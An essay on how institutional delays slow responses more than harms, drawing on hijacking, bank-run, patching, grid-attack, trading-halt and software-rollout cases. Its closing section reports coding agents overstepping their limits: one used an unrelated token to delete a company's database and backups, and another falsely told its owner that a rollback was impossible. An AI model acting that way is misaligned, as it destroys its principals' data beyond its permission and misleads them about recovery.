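Operators restarting a power grid go slowly partly because a faster restart could bring it down again. Other responders wait only because their organisation requires a signature, has no money for the work or is closed until morning. These institutional frictions often slow only the response. A fault spreads without anyone's approval, and an attacker can strike at night, so the friction may add hours or months to the response time (R) and nothing to the harm time (H).

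### An air force with office hours

Early on Monday 17 February 2014, the captain of Ethiopian Airlines flight ET702, from Addis Ababa to Rome, left the cockpit to use the toilet. The co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft, with 202 people on board, to Geneva, where he hoped to get asylum.

Detection was quick. The aircraft sent out the international hijacking code while it was still over Sudan, and Farhang and Grossklags point out that the co-pilot told ground control what he was doing. Italian and French fighter jets escorted the plane through their airspace. But the Swiss Air Force operated only on weekdays from 8 a.m., with a break for lunch. ET702 landed at 6:02 a.m. with about ten minutes of fuel left, nearly two hours before Swiss jets could have taken off.

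No one on board was hurt, and the co-pilot gave himself up to the police. Swiss jets might have made no difference, since Switzerland relied on its neighbours to escort suspicious flights outside office hours. But the French and Italian pilots had no authority to shoot down an aircraft over Switzerland, so the pilots closest to him would not have had permission to stop him if he had meant to crash into a city there.

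A Swiss spokesman blamed the limited hours on budget and staffing. Keeping jets ready around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than three times the 50 hours needed for ten-hour days from Monday to Friday. Switzerland was planning better cover before the hijacking, and it introduced the longer hours in three stages.

| Starting date | When two jets were ready to take off within 15 minutes | Share of the week |
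|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2016 | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays | 30% |
| 2 January 2017 | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day | 42% |
| 31 December 2020 | At all times | 100% |

Neither of the first two stages would have covered a flight that landed at 6:02 a.m., so Switzerland took nearly seven years to close the gap that ET702 had exposed. The last column gives the chance that jets are ready when an emergency such as a radio failure happens at a random time. A hijacker who knows the operating hours can choose a time when no jets are ready.

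### Borrowing during a bank run

On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California. It was the largest one-day run in American history, according to *Lender of Last Resort* (2025). Sablik (2024) reports in *Central Bank Lending Lessons from the 2023 Bank Crisis* that another 62% of deposits was due to leave the next day, but regulators closed the bank first.

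A bank in this position can borrow from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, through its discount window. The bank must pledge securities or loans as collateral, which the Federal Reserve values before lending. *Federal Reserve's Discount Window*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the loan can come quickly if the bank has signed up and pledged its collateral in advance.

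SVB had done little of this. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found that the bank had pledged only limited collateral, had not run test transactions, and couldn't quickly move its securities from the institutions that held them. One of these was the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, which also lends to banks against collateral. The same security can't fully back two loans, so one lender has to release it before the other can rely on it. SVB failed before it could coordinate the release, according to *Federal Home Loan Banks* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

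Another obstacle is that banks are sometimes reluctant to use the discount window because news of it might suggest that they are in trouble, according to Brookings, an American research institute. This may also make them less inclined to practise using it.

A bank that is losing 1% of its deposits a day can spend a day moving collateral with little harm. SVB stood to lose 87% in two days, largely because customers could move their money online without queuing at a branch. Technology had made withdrawals easier but had not removed the paperwork needed for a rescue.

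In its review, the Federal Reserve doubted that faster borrowing would have saved SVB. The Congressional Research Service thinks that trouble with the discount window triggered the failure but was not its underlying cause. GAO found that two other banks, Signature and First Republic, were able to transfer collateral because the lenders involved had agreed procedures for it. Signature still failed on 12 March, and First Republic failed on 1 May. The Congressional Research Service suggests that discount window loans may have made First Republic's failure more orderly and so less costly.

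Office hours then helped the authorities. SVB closed on a Friday, and most bank payments stop over the weekend. By Sunday evening the government had guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, before customers of other banks could start another full day of withdrawals.

### The path of a patch

When someone finds a security flaw in a program, the program's developers write a fix, called a patch, and the owners of the affected computers install it. Both steps take people's time and often require permission. An attacker only needs to know about the flaw and find a computer that still has it.

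In October 2026, developers released patches for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026) traces one of them to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of it.

| Step | Who can delay it | What happened with PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|
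| Discovery and report | Researchers who miss how serious a flaw is, or who take time to check it | First signs in 2024, but the severity became clear only in August 2026, through AI-assisted research |
| Fix | The program's maintainers, who are often volunteers | The work stalled for months |
| Testing and release | Maintainers, and companies that include the program in their own products | Patches for four versions of PHP came out on 21 October 2026 |
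| Installation | Owners of servers, their managers and their suppliers | Owners had to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and whether it had worked |

The longest delay came before a patch existed. A small team of maintainers had known about the bug, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), but *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they couldn't agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation, which pays for some of PHP's development, now wants the companies that depend on the language to fund its security.

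Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). If an attacker got into a server that day, the effective response window (W) was negative, however quickly the owner installed updates. If PHP's maintainers had released a fix at the end of 2024, owners would have had more than 21 months to install it before that first recorded attempt.

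But while an earlier patch would have protected everyone who installed it promptly, it might have exposed everyone else two years sooner, because a patch shows attackers where the old program was wrong. Mass attacks on PHP2Shell began shortly after the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

For this reason, researchers usually keep a flaw secret for a fixed period while the maintainers work on it. According to VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, Anthropic, which makes Claude, allows 90 days and may add 14 more if the maintainers are making progress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to cut this to 30 days for serious flaws, starting in January 2027. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers,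 but if they miss it, attackers may learn of the flaw before a fix exists.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has made the first step in the table much faster. Researchers and companies published about 48,000 flaws in the main public catalogue in 2025 and 93,450 in 2026 by 9 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). They published nearly 15,000 of the 2026 flaws in September, according to research by the credit-rating company Moody's reported in Actuarial Post's *PHP2Shell*.

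Anthropic has used Claude to search widely used open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happened to the results.

| Stage | Findings up to 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
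| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for every finding, without review by the outside firms. Only 1,862 went through that review, so thousands of confirmed findings don't appear among the reports. Some may be duplicates or bugs the maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic admits that it and its partners have confirmed many more flaws than they have had the capacity to report.

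VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding the company has reported or plans to report. Maintainers had received another 4,866 that weren't marked as fixed, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the findings they received, compared with 12% by Anthropic's count.

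The two counts measure different things. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied, while the 217 include only entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on flaws and ends its article with an advertisement for its products, which may explain the tone.

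The difference between the two counts matters most for the trend. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gave Anthropic's own total in September as 421 patches. By early November the total had risen by 208, so maintainers were still releasing about 26 patches a week. Garrity found that only 15 more entries gained the "fixed" mark over the same period, which on its own would mean that repair had almost stopped. In those two months, Claude found 11,813 more possible flaws, or about 57 for every patch.

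Many of these possible flaws will turn out to be harmless, but somebody has to check them first. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, which a huge number of other programs use to transfer data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor (Poireault). Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same flaws that way. If nearly every flaw is marked urgent, the label doesn't help a volunteer decide what to fix first.

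Waiting also has drawbacks. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, so whoever checked those findings probably wasted some effort.

Companies with paid security teams seem to cope better. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Fixes that such companies make to their own products don't appear in the ledger, so the open-source backlog is poor evidence of how fast the whole industry repairs its software. It does show what happens when flaws are found faster but no more people are available to fix them.

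### How long attackers and owners take

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit a new flaw vary widely. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between public disclosure and exploitation for severe flaws in the third quarter of 2026, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked started within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* quotes an average of minus seven days for 2025 from another company, Mandiant. The average can be negative because attackers use some flaws before a patch exists, as they did with PHP2Shell. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* quotes roughly 59 days.

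Companies measure from different starting points and include different flaws, so these figures aren't directly comparable. The averages also leave out flaws that no attacker ever exploits, since those have no time to exploitation, and this makes attackers look faster against flaws in general than they are.

Owners take much longer. Moody's found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data are from February 2026, before most of this year's surge. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws detected on their systems (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*).

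Surveys report shorter repair times. Expert Insights' *Vulnerability Risks Grow As Average Patch Time Hits Four-Weeks, Study Finds* describes a survey by the security company Hackuity in which respondents put the average repair time for critical flaws at four weeks. The two figures may cover different flaws and companies, and respondents may also remember the patches they hurried and forget the server that nobody updated.

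The 84-day gap between Rapid7's three days and Moody's 87 overstates how late the response comes for most companies. Three days is how long the first attacker takes to strike someone, and an attacker may reach any particular company months later or never. SecureWorld reports that in any given month, close to 40% of organisations had a known exploited flaw that had been open for more than 45 days. If an open flaw usually led to a break-in within weeks, most of those organisations would soon have had one.

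None of these figures separates out factories or hospitals, where installation is probably slower. A hospital often can't patch a scanner itself and has to wait for the manufacturer to check that the machine still works safely with the new software. It then has to take the scanner out of use to install the patch. A chemical plant may have to stop production to restart a controller, so its engineers may save up patches for the next planned shutdown. If that shutdown is a year away, finishing the patch a month earlier won't make the plant safe any sooner.

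Attackers also face some institutional friction. Moody's thinks that high computing costs and restricted access to the best AI models currently limit large-scale, fully autonomous attacks, though it expects these barriers to be temporary. Rapid7 found that only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter described AI as a working part of an attack, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets.

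### When an approval is worth the wait

Most flaws never harm anyone. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck findings reported by the French technology site Clubic in November 2026. The share is lower so far for flaws credited to Anthropic, at two out of 442. A backlog of several thousand reports may therefore contain only a few dozen flaws that attackers will use, although nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones.

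Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, the number exploited rises as more flaws are published. Attackers would exploit about 670 of the 48,000 flaws from 2025, but about 1,300 of the 93,450 published by early November 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Christiaan Beek, who leads Rapid7's threat research, that the surge in AI-driven discovery hasn't brought a surge in exploitation. Rapid7's narrower count may partly explain the difference. It tracked only 43 newly exploited flaws in the quarter, all of high or critical severity.

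Attackers exploit so few flaws that owners have time to test most patches before installing them, and skipping the test can do serious damage. Attackers who exploit an ordinary flaw rarely do as much damage in a day as CrowdStrike's faulty file did.

Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on the flaw it fixes. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of breaking a company's main system, at a cost of $200,000, and a week of testing would catch the problem. Testing is then worth $2,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $4 million, the company should test first as long as the chance of a break-in through this flaw during that week is below 1 in 2,000. The chance is probably far lower for a flaw that nobody is exploiting, but it might be 1 in 100 if attackers are trying the flaw on every server they can find. In that case, the week of testing would cost $40,000 on average to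 save $2,000.

A single approval procedure for all patches will therefore be too slow for some and too hasty for others. PHP's maintainers seem to have accepted this. They rushed out the October patches, but *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a further bug that could also let attackers run code did not get an emergency patch.

The argument for testing also doesn't justify an 87-day wait. If a week is enough to find the problems, the other 80 days add risk without making the patch safer. In the Hackuity survey, organisations blamed their delays on operational limitations (43%), budgets (41%), missing skills (29%) and staff turnover (25%). None of these is a safety check, although operational limitations might include systems that a company can't easily stop.

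An hour spent checking a bug report before it goes out can save a maintainer several hours of finding out that it is wrong. Cornelißen's own project also uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software, but someone checks every finding and attaches evidence before a maintainer sees it. The project has reported 120 flaws in 15 programs, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of Anthropic's reports. The comparison is rough, since Cornelißen is describing his own work and maintainers can handle its small number of reports much more easily.

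Approvals can also slow the attacker, if the attacker needs the organisation itself to do something. Anthropic describes how a criminal broke into the email account of a bank's customer and made fake phone calls to obtain a transfer of $1.5 million. The bank detected the fraud with the help of one of Anthropic's models, and could stop the payment only because the money hadn't left yet. Even a short delay before large transfers can therefore prevent a large loss. The same delay wouldn't slow a criminal who steals data through an unpatched server, because that theft doesn't require the bank to do anything.

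## When friction slows damage more, and how systems are built for that

The bank could stop that $1.5 million transfer because the delay held up the criminal but not the bank, which could cancel the payment at once. Friction is most likely to protect people when causing harm takes many slow steps in sequence, someone notices early, and the responders can skip those steps or prepare for them.

Suppose a friction adds a day to each of a harm's ten steps and to each of the responders' two steps. If someone notices the harm after its third step, seven of its ten extra days are still to come. The responders lose two of those to their own delays, so they have five more days than they would have had without the friction. If nobody notices until after the ninth step, only one extra day remains, and the responders are a day worse off. With late detection, the extra days before detection plus the responders'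 extra days (d + r) exceed the harm's total extra days (h).

### Ukraine's hand-operated substations

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, an information centre for the North American electricity industry.

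The attackers needed much of that time because each step depended on the one before. They emailed office staff Word and Excel files that carried a hidden program, which they used to steal passwords. They used the passwords to get from the office network into the network that controls the substations, where they learned to operate three different control systems. They also wrote software to disable the devices that pass commands to the substations, and probably tested it on their own equipment.

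The companies might have caught the attackers at any of these steps, but nobody seems to have been continuously monitoring the control networks. The attackers' long preparations therefore added as much to the detection time as to the harm time, so the defenders gained nothing from the delay.

The repair went much better, although the attackers tried to obstruct it. After opening the circuit breakers, they wiped operators' computers and ruined devices at the substations so that the companies couldn't switch the power back on remotely. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. But the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times (Behr and Sobczak, 2016), and crews used them to restore power within six hours. One company had 30 substations back on in three hours.

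A switch that works only by hand slows both sides, but here it slowed the attackers much more. The crews had to drive to each substation, while the attackers, who worked remotely, would have needed a person at every site. The crews also had few sites to visit. If each visit took half an hour, five crews could deal with 30 substations in three hours.

Manual operation restored power, but two months later the companies were still running their grids under constraints, and the ruined devices were beyond repair. A company that had removed its manual controls, or no longer had staff who knew how to use them, would probably have had to wait for new devices before restoring any power.

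### The steps before a biological attack

A biological attack requires materials, equipment and skill, which gives defenders several steps to watch. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking who has access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. Screening comes early, so a supplier who refuses a suspicious order has noticed the attempt before there is anything to release.

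Suppose an attacker has to get through five steps, each with a 20% chance that someone notices. The attacker gets through all five unnoticed about one time in three. If AI makes one step unnecessary, for example by answering questions the attacker would otherwise have to ask an expert, the chance rises to about two in five. If one of the remaining steps is buying from a supplier, and suppliers improve their screening to catch 60% of attempts, it falls to about one in five. These figures are invented, and the results hold only if the checks are independent. In practice, someone careful enough to pass one check is probably more likely to pass the next.

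Researchers who develop tests and treatments may order from the same suppliers, so a rule that held up every order would delay them too. Suppliers could reduce this delay by approving known laboratories in advance. But the rule stops offering protection once a disease is spreading between people, because the spread doesn't depend on orders. From then on, most of the slow steps fall to responders, who have to develop and test treatments, then make and deliver enough for everyone.

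### Trading halts that also held back buyers

American stock exchanges use friction to slow sudden price changes. Browne (2015), a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, explains the rule at the time. A share could trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most shares, the band extended 5% or 10% above and below that average, and twice as far near the start and end of the trading day. If trading couldn't take place within the band for 15 seconds, it paused for five minutes.

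The rule had its first serious test on Monday 24 August 2015. Prices fell sharply at the opening, and the exchanges halted trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. These products are mostly funds that hold shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange. Four in five such products had no halts.

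When the price of one of these funds drops below the value of the shares it holds, traders can profit by buying it, and their purchases push the price back up. That morning they had trouble working out what the funds were worth. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of the SEC's research note, reports that by 9:35, five minutes after the official opening, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 stocks it lists, and by 9:45 in 86%.

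The halts then hindered the purchases that would have corrected the prices. Clients Browne surveyed said the double-width bands at the opening let the funds fall in larger steps than they could later rise. If a fund drops 20% in one step, from $100 to $80, it needs three rises of up to 10% to get back to $100. With a five-minute pause after the fall and after each of the first two rises, the recovery takes at least 15 minutes.

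One exchange, NYSE Arca, also limited the price at which a fund could reopen after a halt. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, SEC staff concluded that these limits slowed the rebound and may have caused further halts. The limits also had a benefit. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* quotes the SEC's finding that reopening prices varied much less on Arca than on other exchanges, though many orders there went unfilled.

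The late openings also made the fall harder to detect. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 would have paused the whole market for 15 minutes. The largest fund that tracks the index fell by 7.8%, but the published index showed a fall of at most 5.2% because it used Friday's closing prices for stocks that hadn't opened yet. The pause therefore never began, though it might not have helped much, since the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40.

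The halts don't explain all of the disruption. A fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also fell much further than the shares it held, even though those shares opened on time. Browne's respondents credited the halts with preventing a significant number of trades at plainly wrong prices. Browne also traded these funds for a living and wanted wider bands, so he had an interest in fewer halts. ICI, an association of fund companies, thought that the halts had worked but that reopening had not, which means the rule was better at stopping the fall than at restoring the price.

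Regulators kept the halts but changed how they end. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading a share after ten minutes if its home exchange hadn't reopened it. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) requires them to wait for the home exchange unless it has a technical problem. The exchanges also agreed to widen the permitted price range step by step during the reopening auction, so a share can reopen far from its last price if buyers and sellers keep supporting the new one.

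The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) describes the remaining difficulty, which is that bands that are too wide allow trades far from a share's real value, while bands that are too narrow interrupt the trading that reveals it. The order ended the double-width bands at the opening, even though past data suggested that shares might then hit their limits four times as often. In ordinary trading this would cause little disruption, since more than 90% of such cases end within five seconds. The exchanges later said that traders had adjusted to the narrower bands. But when they asked for narrower bands on thinly traded funds as well, the SEC refused in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024) because they hadn't made a good enough case.

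### Releasing a change in stages

Engineers can also add slow steps to a process that had none, such as CrowdStrike's release of its faulty file. In a staged rollout, a company sends a change to a small share of machines, waits, and then sends it to more.

Suppose an update goes to 1% of 8.5 million machines, then to 10% an hour later, and to all of them an hour after that. If the company notices a fault within 20 minutes and stops the rollout, only the first 85,000 machines receive it.

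| Time to notice the fault and stop | Machines affected | Repair work at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 85,000 | 14,000 hours |
| 78 minutes | 850,000 | 142,000 hours |
| More than 2 hours | 8.5 million | 1.4 million hours |

CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to replace its file. At that speed, this schedule would have prevented 90% of the crashes, and stopping within the first hour would have prevented 99%.

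The schedule delays good updates too. An urgent fix takes two hours to reach everyone, and the average machine waits about 1.9 hours. If attackers get into one unprotected machine in 100,000 each hour, and a break-in does 100 times as much harm as a crash, the wait leads to about 160 break-ins, which do as much harm as 16,000 crashes. A faulty update that went to everyone at once would crash 8.4 million more machines than a staged one. Staging is worthwhile if more than about one update in 520 is faulty. For a company that sends three updates a day, that threshold is one faulty update every six months.

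Most updates are less urgent than this. If attackers get into only one machine in ten million each hour, staging is worthwhile even for a company that ships a faulty update once every 48 years. So, as with patch testing, no single schedule suits every update.

The company can also shorten the wait between stages without losing any protection. If it reliably notices faults within 20 minutes, much of that hour is unnecessary. With half an hour between stages, a fault still reaches only 85,000 machines, but an urgent fix reaches everyone in one hour. Because the schedule has two pauses, each minute saved on detection can bring the fix forward by two minutes.

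Detecting faults reliably is the hard part. The first 1% has to include every kind of machine in the later groups, and those machines have to be switched on. If they are all office desktops and the update goes out at midnight, the company may see nothing wrong until morning. A fault that takes a week to appear will reach every group if the rollout takes only hours.

### A fast channel for repair is also a fast channel for damage

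CrowdStrike had skipped staged releases for its detection rules because each hour of delay would leave customers unable to detect a new method of attack. The update that caused the crash went out through this faster channel. There had been little warning, since four earlier updates of the same type, sent in March and April, had caused no trouble.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), published less than three weeks after the crash, lists what the company changed. New detection rules must now go through successive groups of machines before general release, and customers have more control over how they receive them. CrowdStrike also added automated tests for every existing type of rule, a check that each rule has the right number of inputs, and a safeguard against the program reading past the end of the input list. It hired two outside firms to review its code and its release process.

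The tests and the safeguard add little or no delay for customers. Releasing updates to successive groups does slow them down. Giving customers control also creates a problem, because a hospital that lets others try new rules first is less likely to crash, but if every customer waits, nobody tries the rules.

Cloudflare had a second outage of this kind on 5 December 2025, 17 days after the faulty file spread across its network. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. This required examining a larger part of each web request, a change they were introducing gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they switched the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. Switching it off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and websites that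 accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic began to fail.

The damage spread to the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident two minutes later, at 08:50. Engineers reversed the command at 09:11, and everything worked again a minute later. If the correction had gone through hourly stages, most of the affected sites would have been down for another two hours.

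Cloudflare gained nothing by sending the original command through the fast channel. The command switched off a tool that had no effect on customers' traffic, and the urgent protection was going through the slow channel. *Code Orange* (2026), Cloudflare's account of its plan and results, calls the speed "a feature" but says that it is "rarely necessary". Cloudflare now sends most configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong.

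Staging makes each update take longer to arrive, but it doesn't have to reduce the number of updates. One of Cloudflare's systems went through more than 50 releases in a week, often with several under way at once.

Several designs reduce the conflict between fast repair and fast damage.

| Design | What stays fast | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Machines reject a file that breaks a rule | All valid updates | Faults that nobody thought to check for get through |
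| Only a return to the last working version can skip the stages | Undoing a bad change | Undoing a security fix reopens the flaw |
| Different groups of customers use separate copies of a service | Updates for the least critical groups | More copies to run and maintain |
| An emergency channel skips the stages | Urgent fixes | A bad urgent fix reaches everyone |

The second design comes closest to avoiding the dilemma, because the machines have already run the old version successfully. It works best if each machine stores its own copy of that version. Cloudflare's servers now fall back on their last good configuration where possible. If CrowdStrike's program had returned to its previous rules after a crash, many of the laptops that couldn't download a correction might have recovered without a technician.

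But no old version protects against a new attack. A company that needs to send out that protection immediately has to accept some risk that the update is faulty. It can limit this risk by reserving the emergency channel for attacks likely to do more harm during a staged rollout than a faulty update would.

### Limits on automatic removal and powers to stop

After its outage, AWS limited the automatic removal of equipment for each load balancer, which spreads requests across servers. The limit slows removal but not the return to service, so it mainly slows damage.

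Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 70, and faulty checks mark 60 working servers as broken. Without a limit on removals, the load balancer removes all 60, and the remaining 40 are overloaded. If it can remove no more than 20, the service keeps 80 and its customers notice nothing.

The limit does harm when the checks are right. If 30 servers really are broken, removing all of them leaves 70 working ones, enough to handle the full load. With the limit, ten broken servers stay in use among the remaining 80, and about one request in eight fails until engineers step in. If 60 are broken, half the requests fail with the limit, but without it the 40 good servers could handle at most 57% of the load. The limit therefore does the most harm in moderate failures and makes less difference in very large ones.

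An organisation can also respond faster to failures by authorising people or machines in advance to stop something. The trading halts begin after 15 seconds and don't need anyone's permission. Cloudflare's release system can reverse a change without waiting for an engineer.

A power like this is easiest to justify when stopping something by mistake does little harm. Mistakenly halting a rollout delays an update by perhaps an hour, while mistakenly shutting down a hospital's records could harm patients. Even when a mistaken stop would do little harm, the mechanism needs testing. A kill switch caused Cloudflare's December outage. The company had built it to turn off malfunctioning rules and had used it many times. Engineers followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule.

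### Spares, backups and emergency access

Owners can do some of the slow repair work before anything fails. After the Ukrainian attack, SANS and E-ISAC advised electricity companies to count how many spare devices they would need, keep protected copies of important software, and arrange to borrow equipment from other companies. They also recommended practising how to cut off remote access and how to run the grid as separate islands if some equipment couldn't be replaced quickly.

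A company that buys spares for ordinary breakdowns will probably have too few for an attack. Suppose it has one communication device at each of 30 substations, each device fails about once in ten years, and a replacement takes a month to arrive. It can expect three failures a year, so two spares will usually be enough. If an attacker ruins all 30 devices in an afternoon, the company will be 28 short for a month. Keeping 30 spares would cover this, but most of them might become obsolete before they were needed. Sharing a stock with other companies is cheaper, but the stock may be too small if an attacker hits them all on the same day, as happened to the three companies in Ukraine.

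Backups can fail for a similar reason. SANS and E-ISAC suggest copying the disks of some control computers every six to twelve months, partly so that defenders can search the copies for signs of an intruder. The attackers in Ukraine had been inside for more than six months, so a recent copy might have contained their software, and restoring it could have let them back in. A company therefore needs an older copy as well, and has to test that it still works with the current equipment.

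Emergency access, including out-of-band access, lets staff use all these preparations faster. Cloudflare found that in both outages its security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed. Only a handful of people could use its emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. The company has since built backup logins for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026.

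Every additional route also gives attackers another way in. The attackers in Ukraine entered the control networks through the companies' remote connections, which apparently required only a password. SANS and E-ISAC recommend removing connections that nobody needs, requiring a second proof of identity for the rest, and disconnecting each user automatically after a set time. An engineer with a security token can log in again in a minute, but an intruder who needs months to learn the control system would have to get past the token check after every disconnection.

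## Failures of AI agents and models so far

A security token that gives an engineer quick access to a system gives the same quick access to an AI agent, an AI system that acts through software tools. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent used a token to delete the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS got its data back about two days later, although the restoration itself took only 30 minutes.

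### Nine seconds of damage and two days of waiting

The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when its login details failed. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The command deleted the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

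Crane noticed the failure almost at once. Within ten minutes he had written publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and drivers were arriving to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

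Railway had another backup the whole time. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company stores disaster backups off site, whether or not a customer has set up others. But the agent's command had also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. On Sunday, Crane announced that Cooper had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper confirmed the figure to ABC News, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

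It is unclear why Cooper found out so late. Crane's Saturday post quotes Cooper's reply that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", so he had apparently heard about the problem in some form by then. Perhaps he assumed his staff were already restoring the data.

As a rough guess, the deletion happened at 4 p.m. on Friday, the first driver arrived at 8 a.m. on Saturday and the data returned at 4 p.m. on Sunday. The harm time for Saturday's bookings was then 16 hours, and the repair came 32 hours too late. The 30-minute restoration would have finished with more than 15 hours to spare if someone had started it as soon as Crane sent his first message. Most of the delay was institutional, because the problem had to reach someone who knew about the disaster backups and could use them. The misleading interface, a technical fault, probably added to the delay.

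In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that Replit's chief executive later said the data had been recovered. Lemkin wrote at the time that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but that the rollback worked when he tried it. An owner who believes the data is gone may start rebuilding it by hand instead of looking for a copy.

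### A wait that slows only the deletion

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says that Railway didn't warn him it could delete data. He calls every Railway token effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

They agree that the command should not have taken effect at once. When a customer deletes a volume through Railway's website, the company keeps the data for 48 hours in case the customer changes their mind. Commands from other programs skipped this wait. Railway has since extended the wait to those commands, following a principle Abdelwahab describes as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

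The wait adds 48 hours to the harm time and nothing to detection or response, because the owner can undo the deletion immediately. It is a small drawback for customers who need their data deleted immediately, perhaps for legal reasons. Crane proposes adding a confirmation by text message or email that an agent can't complete by itself. This would slow deletions the owner wants by only a minute or so, but it would help less if owners got used to approving the messages without reading them.

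The 48-hour period protects only against deletions that pass through Railway's controls. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's support forum, another customer who had deleted data from inside a working database asked for the same recovery that PocketOS got. The reply called these "two very different scenarios" because PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume, and Railway keeps snapshots for that case. A host can't easily tell a mistaken command inside a customer's database from an intended one.

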